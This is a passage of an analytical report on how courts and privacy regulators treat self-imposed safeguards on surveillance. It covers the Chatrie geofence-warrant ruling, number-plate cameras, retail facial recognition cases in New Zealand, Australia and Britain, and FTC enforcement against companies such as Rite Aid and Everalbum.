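Google was the main recipient of geofence warrants because its Location History service recorded where users' phones were about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. More than 500 million people had switched it on. Google received its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). As the warrants multiplied, Google worked with law enforcement officials to develop a procedure for releasing the data in stages, and police then copied that procedure into their warrant applications.

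The case began with a robbery on 20 May 2019, when a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. In June they obtained a warrant for a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the building, an area of about seven hectares that also took in a church. The search then followed Google's procedure:

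| Step | What Google handed over | Period | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle, without names | One hour, 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Locations inside and outside the circle, still without names | Two hours, 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | No further location data | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it.

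A procedure that no statute required had become part of a court order, which made the condition formally stronger, but the wording was weak. Under the warrant, officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list at the second and third steps by comparing the data with what they knew about the crime. It did not specify how far they had to narrow the list, or require them to succeed. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate opinion that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, noted that the officers first asked for the further data and account details for all 19 phones. They cut the list only because Google insisted, so the practical limit on the search was still the company's willingness to refuse.

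Leaving out names also protected people less than it seems, because location records can lead to someone's home, as Baltimore's pixels could. For three of the nine phones, the second-step data showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

### Why two hours of data still counted as a search

Chatrie asked the trial judge to exclude the evidence. The judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit then held that there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily shared only two hours of data with Google. The full court reheard the case and split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

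On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that there had been a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. The government had argued that so short a record reveals little about a person's life, so the police did not need their warrant and had obtained it only as a precaution.

Kagan answered that two hours of location data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally, and that police can draw the circle around such a place. She said the Fourth Amendment is not limited to serious intrusions, noting that in *Katz* the police had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. She also said a time limit would be hard to apply. If six hours were exempt, she asked, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.?

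Of Kagan's arguments, the one about Google's database matters most for self-imposed limits. Google held a record of everywhere a user had been, and the police could pick out the useful hours after the event. She called this ability "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its intrusive powers". On this reasoning, police cannot avoid the warrant requirement by promising to take only a small part of a comprehensive location record.

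The government also relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others, such as a bank. Location History was optional, so users had arguably chosen to share their movements. The majority disagreed because Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would record their location.

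Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but because the records were Chatrie's property. He asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade privacy when an officer who followed Chatrie's car for the same time would not. The majority replied, persuasively, that an officer has to choose whom to follow beforehand and cannot follow everyone near a credit union on the chance that somebody robs it. But that reply depends on the size of the database, so it is less clear how it applies to a smaller one.

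### What the Fourth Circuit still has to decide

The justices left open whether the search was reasonable, and Google's protocol matters most to that question. A warrant requires probable cause and must describe the search specifically enough that officers do not decide its scope themselves. The Fourth Circuit must now apply both requirements to each step.

Chatrie compares the first step to the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was written to abolish, because it exposed everyone nearby without individual suspicion. He objects that the later steps let the police choose the phones. The government replies that officers had good reason to think Google held information that would help solve the crime, and that they used their discretion reasonably. Jackson would already have held the second and third steps unlawful, because officers could obtain more sensitive data without going back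 to the magistrate.

Her objection concerns the protocol's main weakness. Releasing data in stages exposes fewer people than releasing it all at once, but it lets the police and Google, rather than the magistrate, decide who deserves closer attention. The obvious remedy would be to require officers to return to the magistrate before each step and explain their choice. That would keep Google's stages but give a judge the power to refuse, which Google had exercised on its own authority.

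A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. By 20 October the court had scheduled a hearing, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Chatrie is unlikely to benefit, because the courts will probably admit the evidence anyway on the ground that the officers relied on a warrant in good faith, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The same article also describes it as uncertain whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant at all.

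### How a storage change ended the practice

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Google had made the protocol obsolete for its own data. In July 2025 it began storing Location History on users' devices instead of its servers, and it told the justices it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought this was a good reason not to have taken the case.

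Storing location data on users' phones protects people more reliably than Google's protocol did. Under the protocol, Google's staff had to review every request, more than 11,000 in a single year, and resist the excessive ones. Now Google has no data to hand over. Police with a warrant can still examine the phone of someone they already suspect, but they cannot find out from Google which users were near a crime. Google adopted both measures voluntarily, though, and could presumably move the data back.

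Other companies also hold location records. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have received geofence warrants, although Google was the only company known to respond to them. NC Criminal Law cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice says its apps collect precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them. After *Chatrie*, police who want such records will normally need a valid warrant, whether or not the company has a protocol.

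### Number-plate cameras after *Chatrie*

The ruling came five months after Norfolk's win, and it cuts both ways for the city. The four main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Type of record | Frequency | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone company's location records | About 101 a day | 7 days requested | Search |
| Baltimore (2021) | Aerial images | One a second in daylight | 45 days stored | Search |
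| Norfolk (2026) | Photographs of number plates | 2 to 3 a day for each of the two drivers | 21 days stored | No search, under appeal |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | About 720 a day | 2 hours requested | Search |

How often the cameras recorded a person explains these results better than the time span does, since the shortest record counted as a search and a 21-day record did not. A city that wants to stay within the law would therefore do more by limiting the number of its cameras than by deleting the data a week sooner.

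The drivers can now argue that the Norfolk judge used the wrong test. According to Soyfer and Frommer, his test protected drivers only if the cameras catalogued "the whole, or nearly the whole," of a person's movements, whereas Kagan rejected the idea that protection starts only when an intrusion goes too far. Norfolk's officers can also search records of past movements, as the police did with Google's. The city's best reply is that a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices with its owner, while the cameras record only cars on public roads. Kagan relied on that difference to explain why an older ruling that let police follow a car with a radio beeper did not help the government.

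Trial judges have since disagreed about the cameras. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma excluded evidence from a deputy who had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate (Sanders 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The search returned a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. In November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive and admitted similar evidence, holding that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, is considering the same question in *United States v. Sturdivant*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the American Civil Liberties Union asked it on 9 November to require a warrant (Crocker 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

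More than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for number-plate readers without waiting for the appeals courts, amid protests and cases of officers using the systems to stalk women (Tokson 2026, *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*).

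## How do privacy regulators judge safeguards that shops adopt for themselves?

Privacy regulators usually judge the safeguards that shops adopt for themselves, because shops do not face the constitutional tests that apply to the police. Regulators in three countries have examined several companies that had set their own conditions. The New Zealand regulator accepted the conditions, and the British regulator closed a case after the company promised better ones. The Australian regulator twice found a system unlawful despite the company's conditions, although a tribunal has since overturned part of one of those decisions.

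### A supermarket trial in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island, a grocery co-operative, used live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner had recommended a trial, and the Commissioner's staff commented on the safeguards as the company designed them. Each store had its own watchlist of people involved in violence, threats or high-value theft, and two trained employees had to check each alert before anyone acted.

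The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, many of them of the same regular shoppers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary of the regulator's findings. The system deleted 99.999% of the images within a minute, all but about 2,260. It produced 1,742 alerts, roughly one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches but not the other 534, nearly a third, so the human check probably spared many customers an accusation.

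The two-person check sometimes failed. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's critical post on a civil liberties website, draws on the inquiry's full report. In up to 13 cases, staff approached someone without the check or learned afterwards that they had the wrong person. Poor notes left another 104 cases unclear, including 31 in which staff had definitely approached someone but had not recorded whether the match was right. Sagen adds the 13 and the 104 to get 117 potential failures. That is an upper limit, since a missing note does not show that the customer was innocent, but the true number could be well above 13.

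Foodstuffs had also not checked its watchlists for low-quality images before the trial, which contributed to a serious misidentification. The US Federal Trade Commission included poor images among the failings it alleged against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

The evidence of benefit is weaker than the scale of the trial suggests. RNZ (2024) reported that an evaluator paid by Foodstuffs estimated a 16% reduction in harmful behaviour. The plan was to compare the trial stores with similar stores without cameras, but those stores did not report regularly, so the evaluator had to rely on changes over time. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* noted that Foodstuffs said the cameras had prevented 130 incidents of assault and abuse in 25 stores over six months, but had reported 130 such incidents in all 320 of its stores in an earlier six-month period. Even if the trial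 stores had more crime than most, these figures are hard to reconcile unless staff recorded incidents far more carefully during the trial.

### How safeguards made a high intrusion acceptable

In June 2025 the Commissioner found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act 2020. The Commissioner first considered shoppers who had done nothing wrong. The intrusion on them was high because the cameras captured every visitor's face, and supermarkets are an essential service that people cannot easily avoid. In any given week, 95% of New Zealanders shop at a store owned by one of two companies, according to the law firm Simpson Grierson.

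The safeguards reduced the intrusion to what the Commissioner called an acceptable level. Because the system deleted unmatched images at once, the trial had very little effect on most visitors' privacy. The narrow watchlist limited the cameras' use to a serious problem, and the staff check and a higher matching threshold reduced the risk of accusing the wrong person. The Commissioner also accepted that the system had reduced serious violence, a benefit to weigh against the remaining intrusion.

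Foodstuffs tightened its rules during the trial, raising the matching threshold from 90% to 92.5% after two misidentifications. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner listed this change among the main safeguards.

The Commissioner was less sure about bias, and could not be completely confident that the software worked equally well for Māori and Pacific people. It came from overseas, and its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, although they had used images of similar groups in Australia. The Commissioner therefore insisted on human checks. The trial could not show whether the software was biased, because Foodstuffs had not recorded the ethnicity of the people it misidentified.

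Before making the system permanent or adding stores, Foodstuffs had to:

- update its documents and system settings to match what staff did in practice;
- review whether 92.5% was high enough;
- keep the watchlist to serious harm and not extend it to ordinary shoplifting;
- check that it had formally banned the people on the list from the store;
- monitor whether skin tone affected accuracy or the way staff responded.

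The finding applied only to the trial, with these safeguards in place. Warner reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the finding was "not a green light" for other retailers. Each would have to show that it needed the technology.

Sagen doubts that a regulator can impartially judge a trial that it proposed and worked on closely. That concern is fair, and publishing the report only partly addresses it. But the regulator's early involvement also strengthened the safeguards, since Foodstuffs adopted immediate deletion on the regulator's recommendation.

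### Did the trial's conditions become law?

New Zealand soon had binding rules for this technology. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025), issued on 21 July 2025, has the same legal status as the privacy principles in the Act. It took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems, and organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. The regulator was already drafting the code during the inquiry, so the trial was at most one influence on it.

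| Foodstuffs' condition | Nearest duty in the code | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Delete unmatched faces at once, and matches that led to no action by midnight | Keep information no longer than its lawful purpose requires | No time limit |
| Remove people from the watchlist after two years | The same duty | No time limit |
| List only people involved in serious harm | Use biometrics only if necessary and proportionate | No list of offences |
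| Leave out under-18s and vulnerable people | Collect information fairly, especially from children | No ban |
| Do not share watchlists between stores | Disclose information only for the original purpose or under an exception | A company could make sharing one of its purposes |
| Require a 92.5% match | Take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy | No threshold |
| Have two trained staff check each alert | Adopt reasonable safeguards | No express duty to have a person check |
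| Let only trained, authorised staff use the system | Take reasonable security measures | No express duty to train staff |
| Do not use the images to train software | Do not use information for unrelated purposes | Exceptions, including some research |
| Put up signs and publish information online | Give clear and conspicuous notice of the purpose and any alternative | Stronger |
| Review the system after errors | None | No express duty to review |

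In the strict sense, a voluntary safeguard has hardened into a rule only if the code sets the same limit in recognisable words. Only the rule on public notice clearly meets that test. The code includes none of the trial's numbers, so a shop that lowered its threshold to 85% would not automatically break it, though the shop might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to be accurate.

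The code turns much of the Commissioner's reasoning into law. A business must show that the technology works for its purpose and that a less intrusive method would not work as well. It must adopt reasonable safeguards and believe, on reasonable grounds, that the use is proportionate, taking account of the cultural effects on Māori. A public benefit need only outweigh the privacy risk, but a private benefit to the business must outweigh it "to a substantial degree". A shop that wants to prevent assaults on staff therefore has an easier case than one that wants to reduce its losses from theft.

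The code allows trials similar to Foodstuffs'. A business that can't yet show that its system is effective and necessary may test it for up to six months, and extend the test once by up to another six. It must still have safeguards and a proportionate plan from the first day. Foodstuffs' trial lasted seven months, so it would have needed an extension.

Guidance may eventually supply the missing detail. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *How retailers can protect personal information* (September 2026) promised shops comprehensive guidance on facial recognition but gave no release date. The Commissioner must begin reviewing the code by 3 November 2028.

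### Bunnings and the value of instant deletion

Australian privacy law generally requires consent before an organisation collects sensitive information, which includes biometric data. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the relevant exception applies when a company has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct connected with its business, and reasonably believes that it needs the information to take appropriate action.

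Bunnings, a hardware chain, scanned customers' faces in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 to identify repeat offenders. Its system deleted non-matching customers' data in an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*. In November 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, nevertheless found that Bunnings had broken the law. Customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, and the company lacked proper training and policies. Kind also thought scanning everyone went further than the problem required.

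Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider a regulator's decision, to review the finding, and partly succeeded in February 2026. The tribunal held that Bunnings did not need consent, because it could reasonably use the cameras against serious retail crime by repeat offenders. It relied on the violence staff faced, the size and layout of the stores, and customers' access to tools such as axes and drills. It also gave weight to Bunnings' data security and how little data the company kept.

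Deleting the data within milliseconds helped Bunnings justify its system but did not exempt the company from the law. The tribunal agreed with Kind that Bunnings had collected biometric information from everyone who walked in, however briefly it held the data. If the tribunal had decided otherwise, a shop with fast enough software could have scanned millions of people without having to justify the scanning. The English judges in *Bridges* likewise treated immediate deletion as a safeguard rather than an exemption.

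The tribunal upheld the rest of Kind's findings. Bunnings had not properly informed customers and should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, according to Kind's office, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The system's good engineering did not make up for these failures. But Bunnings could put up better signs and write a risk assessment without switching off its cameras, so it had won on the point that mattered most to its plans.

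Kind did not appeal. The OAIC (2026) updated its guidance on when shops can do without consent, and said the law still sets a high bar. On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would install facial recognition in most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027 (Information Age, *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia*, 2026). It promised to delete unmatched faces within two seconds. That is a maximum and the earlier figure was an average, so the two are not directly comparable. No Australian statute sets either figure. The regulator said it had not been involved in approving the plan.

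John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, objects that such a system treats every customer as a suspect until the software clears them. The tribunal acknowledged the intrusion into customers' privacy but thought the risk to staff justified it in these stores. Neither argument depends much on the deletion time, and people who object to the initial scan will still object to one that lasts four milliseconds.

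### Why the same safeguard failed Kmart

Kmart, a discount chain owned by the same company as Bunnings, used facial recognition from 2020 to 2022 to catch people committing refund fraud. Like Bunnings, it kept few of the images. It told The New Daily (2025) that it had retained only those that matched someone known or reasonably suspected to have committed refund fraud. Kind still ruled against it in August 2025.

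The crucial difference was the purpose. Kmart used the cameras to detect refund fraud, which happens at the returns counter, but they scanned everyone who came into the store. Kind weighed the value of the fraudulent returns against Kmart's profits, and considered the system's limited effectiveness and the number of people affected. She wrote that the system may have been "effective and convenient", but that this did not make it necessary to collect every visitor's biometric data, according to iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*.

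Kmart's watchlist also had looser controls than Foodstuffs'. According to the law firm KHQ, staff could mark a customer acting suspiciously, and the system would flag that person on each visit. Deletion protects only people who do not match, so it does not help an innocent person an employee has added to the list.

Wesfarmers, which owns both chains, replied that threats against staff over refunds rose by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025. It was presenting refund fraud as a safety problem, the kind of problem that later persuaded the tribunal in the Bunnings case. But Kmart had stopped using the cameras two years before that period, so the increase is weak evidence of what they had prevented. The tribunal is also reviewing the Kmart decision, with hearings due in early 2027, and will have to decide how far its reasoning on violence extends to fraud.

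### Facewatch: promises that closed a case

The British company Facewatch supplies shops with facial recognition and a shared national watchlist. If one subscriber adds a suspected thief, others can receive an alert when that person enters their shops. In February 2022 the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, told the company that its system broke several basic rules, including those on fairness, how long data may be kept, and the processing of biometric and criminal records. The ICO also said the company had failed to protect children's rights properly.

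The ICO (2023) closed its Facewatch case in March 2023 without taking action. Facewatch had agreed to focus on repeat offenders and people who committed significant offences, to appoint a data protection officer, and to keep vulnerable people off the list. The ICO accepted the changes already made and those still to come. The list of steps is blacked out in the public version of its closing letter, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the company has kept all its promises. The ICO reserved the right to reopen the case if new information appeared.

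The decision was narrow, but by May 2023 Facewatch was claiming that the regulator had found it "fully compliant" with data protection law. According to emails released by the ICO, an ICO lawyer called such statements misleading and demanded that the company stop making them. The regulator explained that it had judged particular aspects of the service at one moment and might take a different view if the service changed. Facewatch apologised and withdrew the claim.

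Facewatch also advertises a certificate stating that its use of the technology complies with the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which police forces must have regard to. Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, approved the certificate and has since become a non-executive director of the company. Even with the certificate, Facewatch must still comply with data protection law.

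*Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the supermarket chain planned to expand its use of Facewatch from about 55 stores to 200 by the end of 2026. It also reports that 90% of the people identified did not come back, which could mean that they stopped stealing or that they went to other shops. Staff have wrongly thrown out a shopper after an alert. In 2026 a former security guard said that shop workers could maliciously add people to the watchlist, and claimed to know of 10 to 15 cases, Biometric Update reported. Sampson replied that the system has strict rules and built-in safeguards against misuse. The guard's claim is one person's account, but a company's written policy cannot settle whether such misuse happens.

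### Serco Leisure: consultation was not enough

In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record staff attendance. The system covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. Serco said it had consulted its staff, they had received the system well, and outside lawyers had approved it. It also complained that the regulator had known about the system for some years, according to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*.

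None of this answered the regulator's main objection, that ID cards or fobs would have been enough. Serco had also presented the scans as a condition of getting paid and offered no alternative, so employees were hardly free to refuse. Serco is an employer rather than a shop, but the ICO applied the same law as it had to Facewatch. The ICO had accepted Facewatch's purpose, however, and could ask it to improve its safeguards. Better safeguards would not have helped Serco, because it did not need the biometric data.

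### What an approved code of conduct can do

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and the version Britain has kept give voluntary rules a formal role. Under Article 40, a trade association can draft a code of conduct for its members and submit it to the regulator for approval. An accredited body must monitor private companies' compliance and can suspend or exclude a member that breaks the code. A company's own policy, however strict, has no such status.

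A company can cite its compliance with an approved code as "an element" in showing that it meets its legal duties. Compliance also counts when the company assesses a system's risks, and Article 83 requires regulators to consider it when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large the fine should be. Joining a code and then ignoring it could hurt a company, since it could hardly claim that it didn't know what good practice was.

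An industry code of conduct cannot make unlawful processing lawful. The company still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs people's rights. To identify people from their biometric data, it must also satisfy one of the conditions in Article 9. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the limits of such codes in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A public register listed people's discharge from insolvency for only six months, but SCHUFA kept the same information for three years, as an approved industry code allowed. The court held that the code could not justify a result that differed from the GDPR's own test, and that keeping the data after it had left the register was unlawful.

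The same reasoning would apply to a trade association's code for shop cameras. Retailers could agree on deletion times and staff checks, and a regulator might treat them more leniently as a result, but they could not decide for themselves that they had a good enough reason to scan everyone. The British government's planned code for businesses would have a different status, because ministers intend to give it a statutory basis.

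### Where the decisions agree and where they conflict

| Company | Purpose | People on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodstuffs | Preventing violence, threats and high-value theft | People involved in such incidents at that store | Lawful during the trial |
| Bunnings | Protecting people and stock from repeat offenders | Known offenders | Use lawful on review, but notice and governance were not |
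| Kmart | Detecting refund fraud | People known or suspected to have committed it | Unlawful, under review |
| Facewatch | Preventing crime in subscribers' shops | People added by any subscriber | Breaches in 2022, case closed after changes |
| Serco Leisure | Recording staff attendance | More than 2,000 employees | Unlawful |

The shops' purposes explain these results better than their technical safeguards do. Bunnings and Kmart both discarded unmatched faces, but only Bunnings could point to a serious risk of violence. Safeguards mattered most, and could change the outcome, where a regulator or tribunal already accepted that the problem was serious and that milder methods were inadequate. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample because regulators chose which companies to investigate.

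Kind and the tribunal both knew how quickly Bunnings deleted the data, but they disagreed about whether scanning everyone was proportionate. They also treated careless administration differently from New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, who told Foodstuffs to correct documents that did not match its practice before expanding. Kind and the tribunal found that Bunnings' missing risk assessment was part of a breach of the law.

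Regulators differ most sharply on shared watchlists. Foodstuffs' ban on sharing was one of the conditions that made its trial acceptable, so someone wrongly listed at one supermarket could still shop at the next. Facewatch's service depends on sharing, so a person wrongly listed by one shop can be flagged at others, yet the ICO closed its case. The examples it published of Facewatch's improvements include no limit on how far an entry can be shared.

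## When can a deployer be held to its own conditions?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Facewatch kept its promises to the ICO. More is known about the Metropolitan Police during its early facial recognition trials and about US federal agents who track phones. Both kept some of their own conditions and broke others. Where no statute covers the technology, anyone who wants to enforce a broken condition has to use general law, mainly consumer protection, public law and negligence, or get the condition written into a lawsuit settlement.

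### Do deployers keep their own conditions?

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, examined the last six of ten trial deployments that the force ran between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, watched officers in the control room and attended their briefings and debriefings. Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer there, led the legal analysis. The cameras raised 46 alerts during those six deployments, of which the researchers could analyse 42:

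- Officers rejected 16 as not credible.
- They tried to stop 26 people but lost four of them in the crowd.
- They checked the identity of the other 22 and found that eight alerts were right and 14 were wrong.

Eight of the 42 alerts, or 19%, were verifiably correct. That is a minimum, because nobody checked 20 of the people flagged. If the system had been right about all 20, the figure would have been 67%. Neither figure can be compared with the much lower error rates that police forces publish, which divide false alerts by all the faces scanned.

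The results are more revealing about human review. Every briefing reminded officers that an alert did not prove identity, yet nearly two thirds of the alerts they believed and then checked were wrong. The control room sometimes radioed a description to the street while staff were still discussing the match, and officers tried to stop the person each time. On the last day, officers with handheld devices often overruled the control room when it decided to leave someone alone.

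Other conditions also differed from practice:

| What the force said | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Staff would review the watchlist no more than two days before a deployment | Staff compiled the Soho list nearly two weeks ahead, and some entries were out of date |
| Turning away from the cameras was "not an indicator of suspicion" | Six months later, in Romford, officers arrested four people who had avoided the cameras |
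| Signs and leaflets would let people give informed consent | On the first morning in Soho, people reached the signs only after the cameras had filmed them |
| People were on the Stratford list because of violent offences | A senior officer said "locally relevant" offences also counted |

One alert in Soho matched a man listed as wanted for serious violence. He told officers that the courts had already dealt with the case, and a more current database showed him as wanted only for malicious communications. Fussey and Murray doubted that this lesser offence would have put him on the list. In Romford, officers stopped a 15-year-old boy whose case was also closed, and he set off a second alert when he walked past again that afternoon.

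Staff had to copy records by hand from several databases, which made it hard to do the two-day review. The force dropped the pledge from its data protection assessment before the Romford deployments, bringing the written rule closer to its practice. But it also tightened a condition by limiting the "wanted" group to violent offences from December 2018. Six days of an early trial are weak evidence of how the force behaves now, although the identical watchlist sizes that came up in *Thompson and Carlo* suggest that preparing the lists may still be a problem.

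US federal agents had a firmer rule for *cell-site simulators*, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect and reveal their identity and location. Congress had passed no statute specifically for them. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security told its agents to get a warrant before using one, except in emergencies and a few other cases. *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* (2023), a report by the department's inspector general, found that in the cases reviewed, agents from the two agencies had obtained warrants where they needed them. In emergencies, however, they did not always get the separate court order required by both the policy and an older phone-surveillance statute.

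The department's policy may have contributed to the confusion. It treats a suspect's likely escape as an emergency, for example, but the older statute does not. One of the six recommendations was that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) make sure its agents could tell the two definitions apart. Another audit that year found that ICE, the Secret Service and the border agency had bought phone location data without the privacy assessment that departmental policy and a 2002 Act required.

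### Broken promises to consumers

American consumer law comes closest to enforcing a promise simply because a company made it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC regards a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. This applies even to promises the company was free not to make.

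Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo storage app called Ever and told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on. According to the FTC, the company switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and those users could not turn it off. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

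The company settled in 2021. It had to obtain users' express consent before applying facial recognition, delete the photos it should already have deleted, and delete the models and algorithms it had built from users' pictures. The last requirement is the strongest deterrent, because a company that only has to delete the photos can keep the software it trained on them.

A company cannot easily escape a promise by rewriting it afterwards. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new version to data that customers had provided under the old one. This limits how far a company can weaken its terms for information it already holds, though it can still offer weaker terms to new customers.

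Enforcement can come more than a decade after a breach. In March 2026 the FTC accused the dating site OkCupid of giving nearly three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014, contrary to its own privacy policy (PPC Land, *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*, 2026). Under the proposed order, OkCupid and its affiliate Match must not misrepresent their privacy practices for 20 years, but they paid no penalty (Venable, *FTC OkCupid Settlement*, 2026). Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing. It said in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026).

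The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 of the FTC Act, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the resulting order. Customers cannot sue under the Act. The FTC also cannot use it against a police force, so a force's broken promises to the public need a different remedy.

### Rite Aid: liability without a promise

When a company has made no promises about a system, regulators need another basis for holding it to account. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. It did not tell customers about the system and told staff not to reveal it. The FTC therefore relied on the ban on *unfair* practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that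 benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that false alerts injured customers. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. They searched an 11-year-old girl after one false alert. In another case, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country.

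Rite Aid did have rules, but it had kept them internal. The FTC used them to show that the company understood the risks and had failed to control them:

- Watchlist photos were supposed to have even lighting, with both ears visible and no glasses. Staff regularly added blurred, badly lit or partly hidden faces.
- Stores were supposed to give operators one to two hours of training. In nearly all cases the company had no record that they had done so.
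- Employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two thirds of them.
- Some alerts told staff only to observe a customer or offer help. Staff recorded asking such customers to leave more often than observing them.

The FTC charged Rite Aid with failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, not with breaking these rules as such. It also listed precautions the company had never adopted, such as testing the software's accuracy before using it. An internal presentation recommending the system's expansion named only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

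Rite Aid's settlement with the FTC banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the company also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it used other automated biometric surveillance, it would have to tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them because of an alert. In effect, the order imposed safeguards that some other shops had adopted voluntarily.

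Rite Aid's earlier statements to customers also led to an enforceable order. In 2010 the FTC accused the company of misrepresenting how well it protected personal information, and Rite Aid settled by agreeing to a data security order enforceable for at least 20 years. In 2023 the FTC charged it with violating that order, partly by ignoring its own policies for vetting suppliers.

Rite Aid settled, so no judge decided whether missing safeguards made its facial recognition unfair. The case still gives other American shops a reason to adopt safeguards, but little certainty about which are enough. What counts as enough also depends on the FTC's priorities, which can change with its leadership.

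### When a British authority must follow its published policy

British public law can hold a police force or government department to its stated policies. The leading case concerns immigration detention. In 2006 the Home Office faced a scandal after it released foreign prisoners without considering whether to deport them. Under its published policy, people awaiting deportation were normally to remain free, but officials secretly began detaining almost every foreign prisoner at the end of their sentence. Walumba Lumba, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Kadian Mighty, from Jamaica, sued for false imprisonment.

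In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three for two foreign nationals detained under a secret policy that contradicted the published one. An authority must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, and it cannot apply a contradictory secret one, because people need to know the policy to argue their case under it. The principle applies even when no statute requires the policy, so it can cover a police force's published rules on facial recognition.

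The judges found that the Home Office would lawfully have detained both men anyway under the published policy, and a majority awarded each of them only £1. The man stopped in Soho could have argued that the force had broken its published pledge to review the watchlist within two days. But he would have faced a similar difficulty, because he was still wanted for another offence and officers could have arrested him for it if they had met him by chance.

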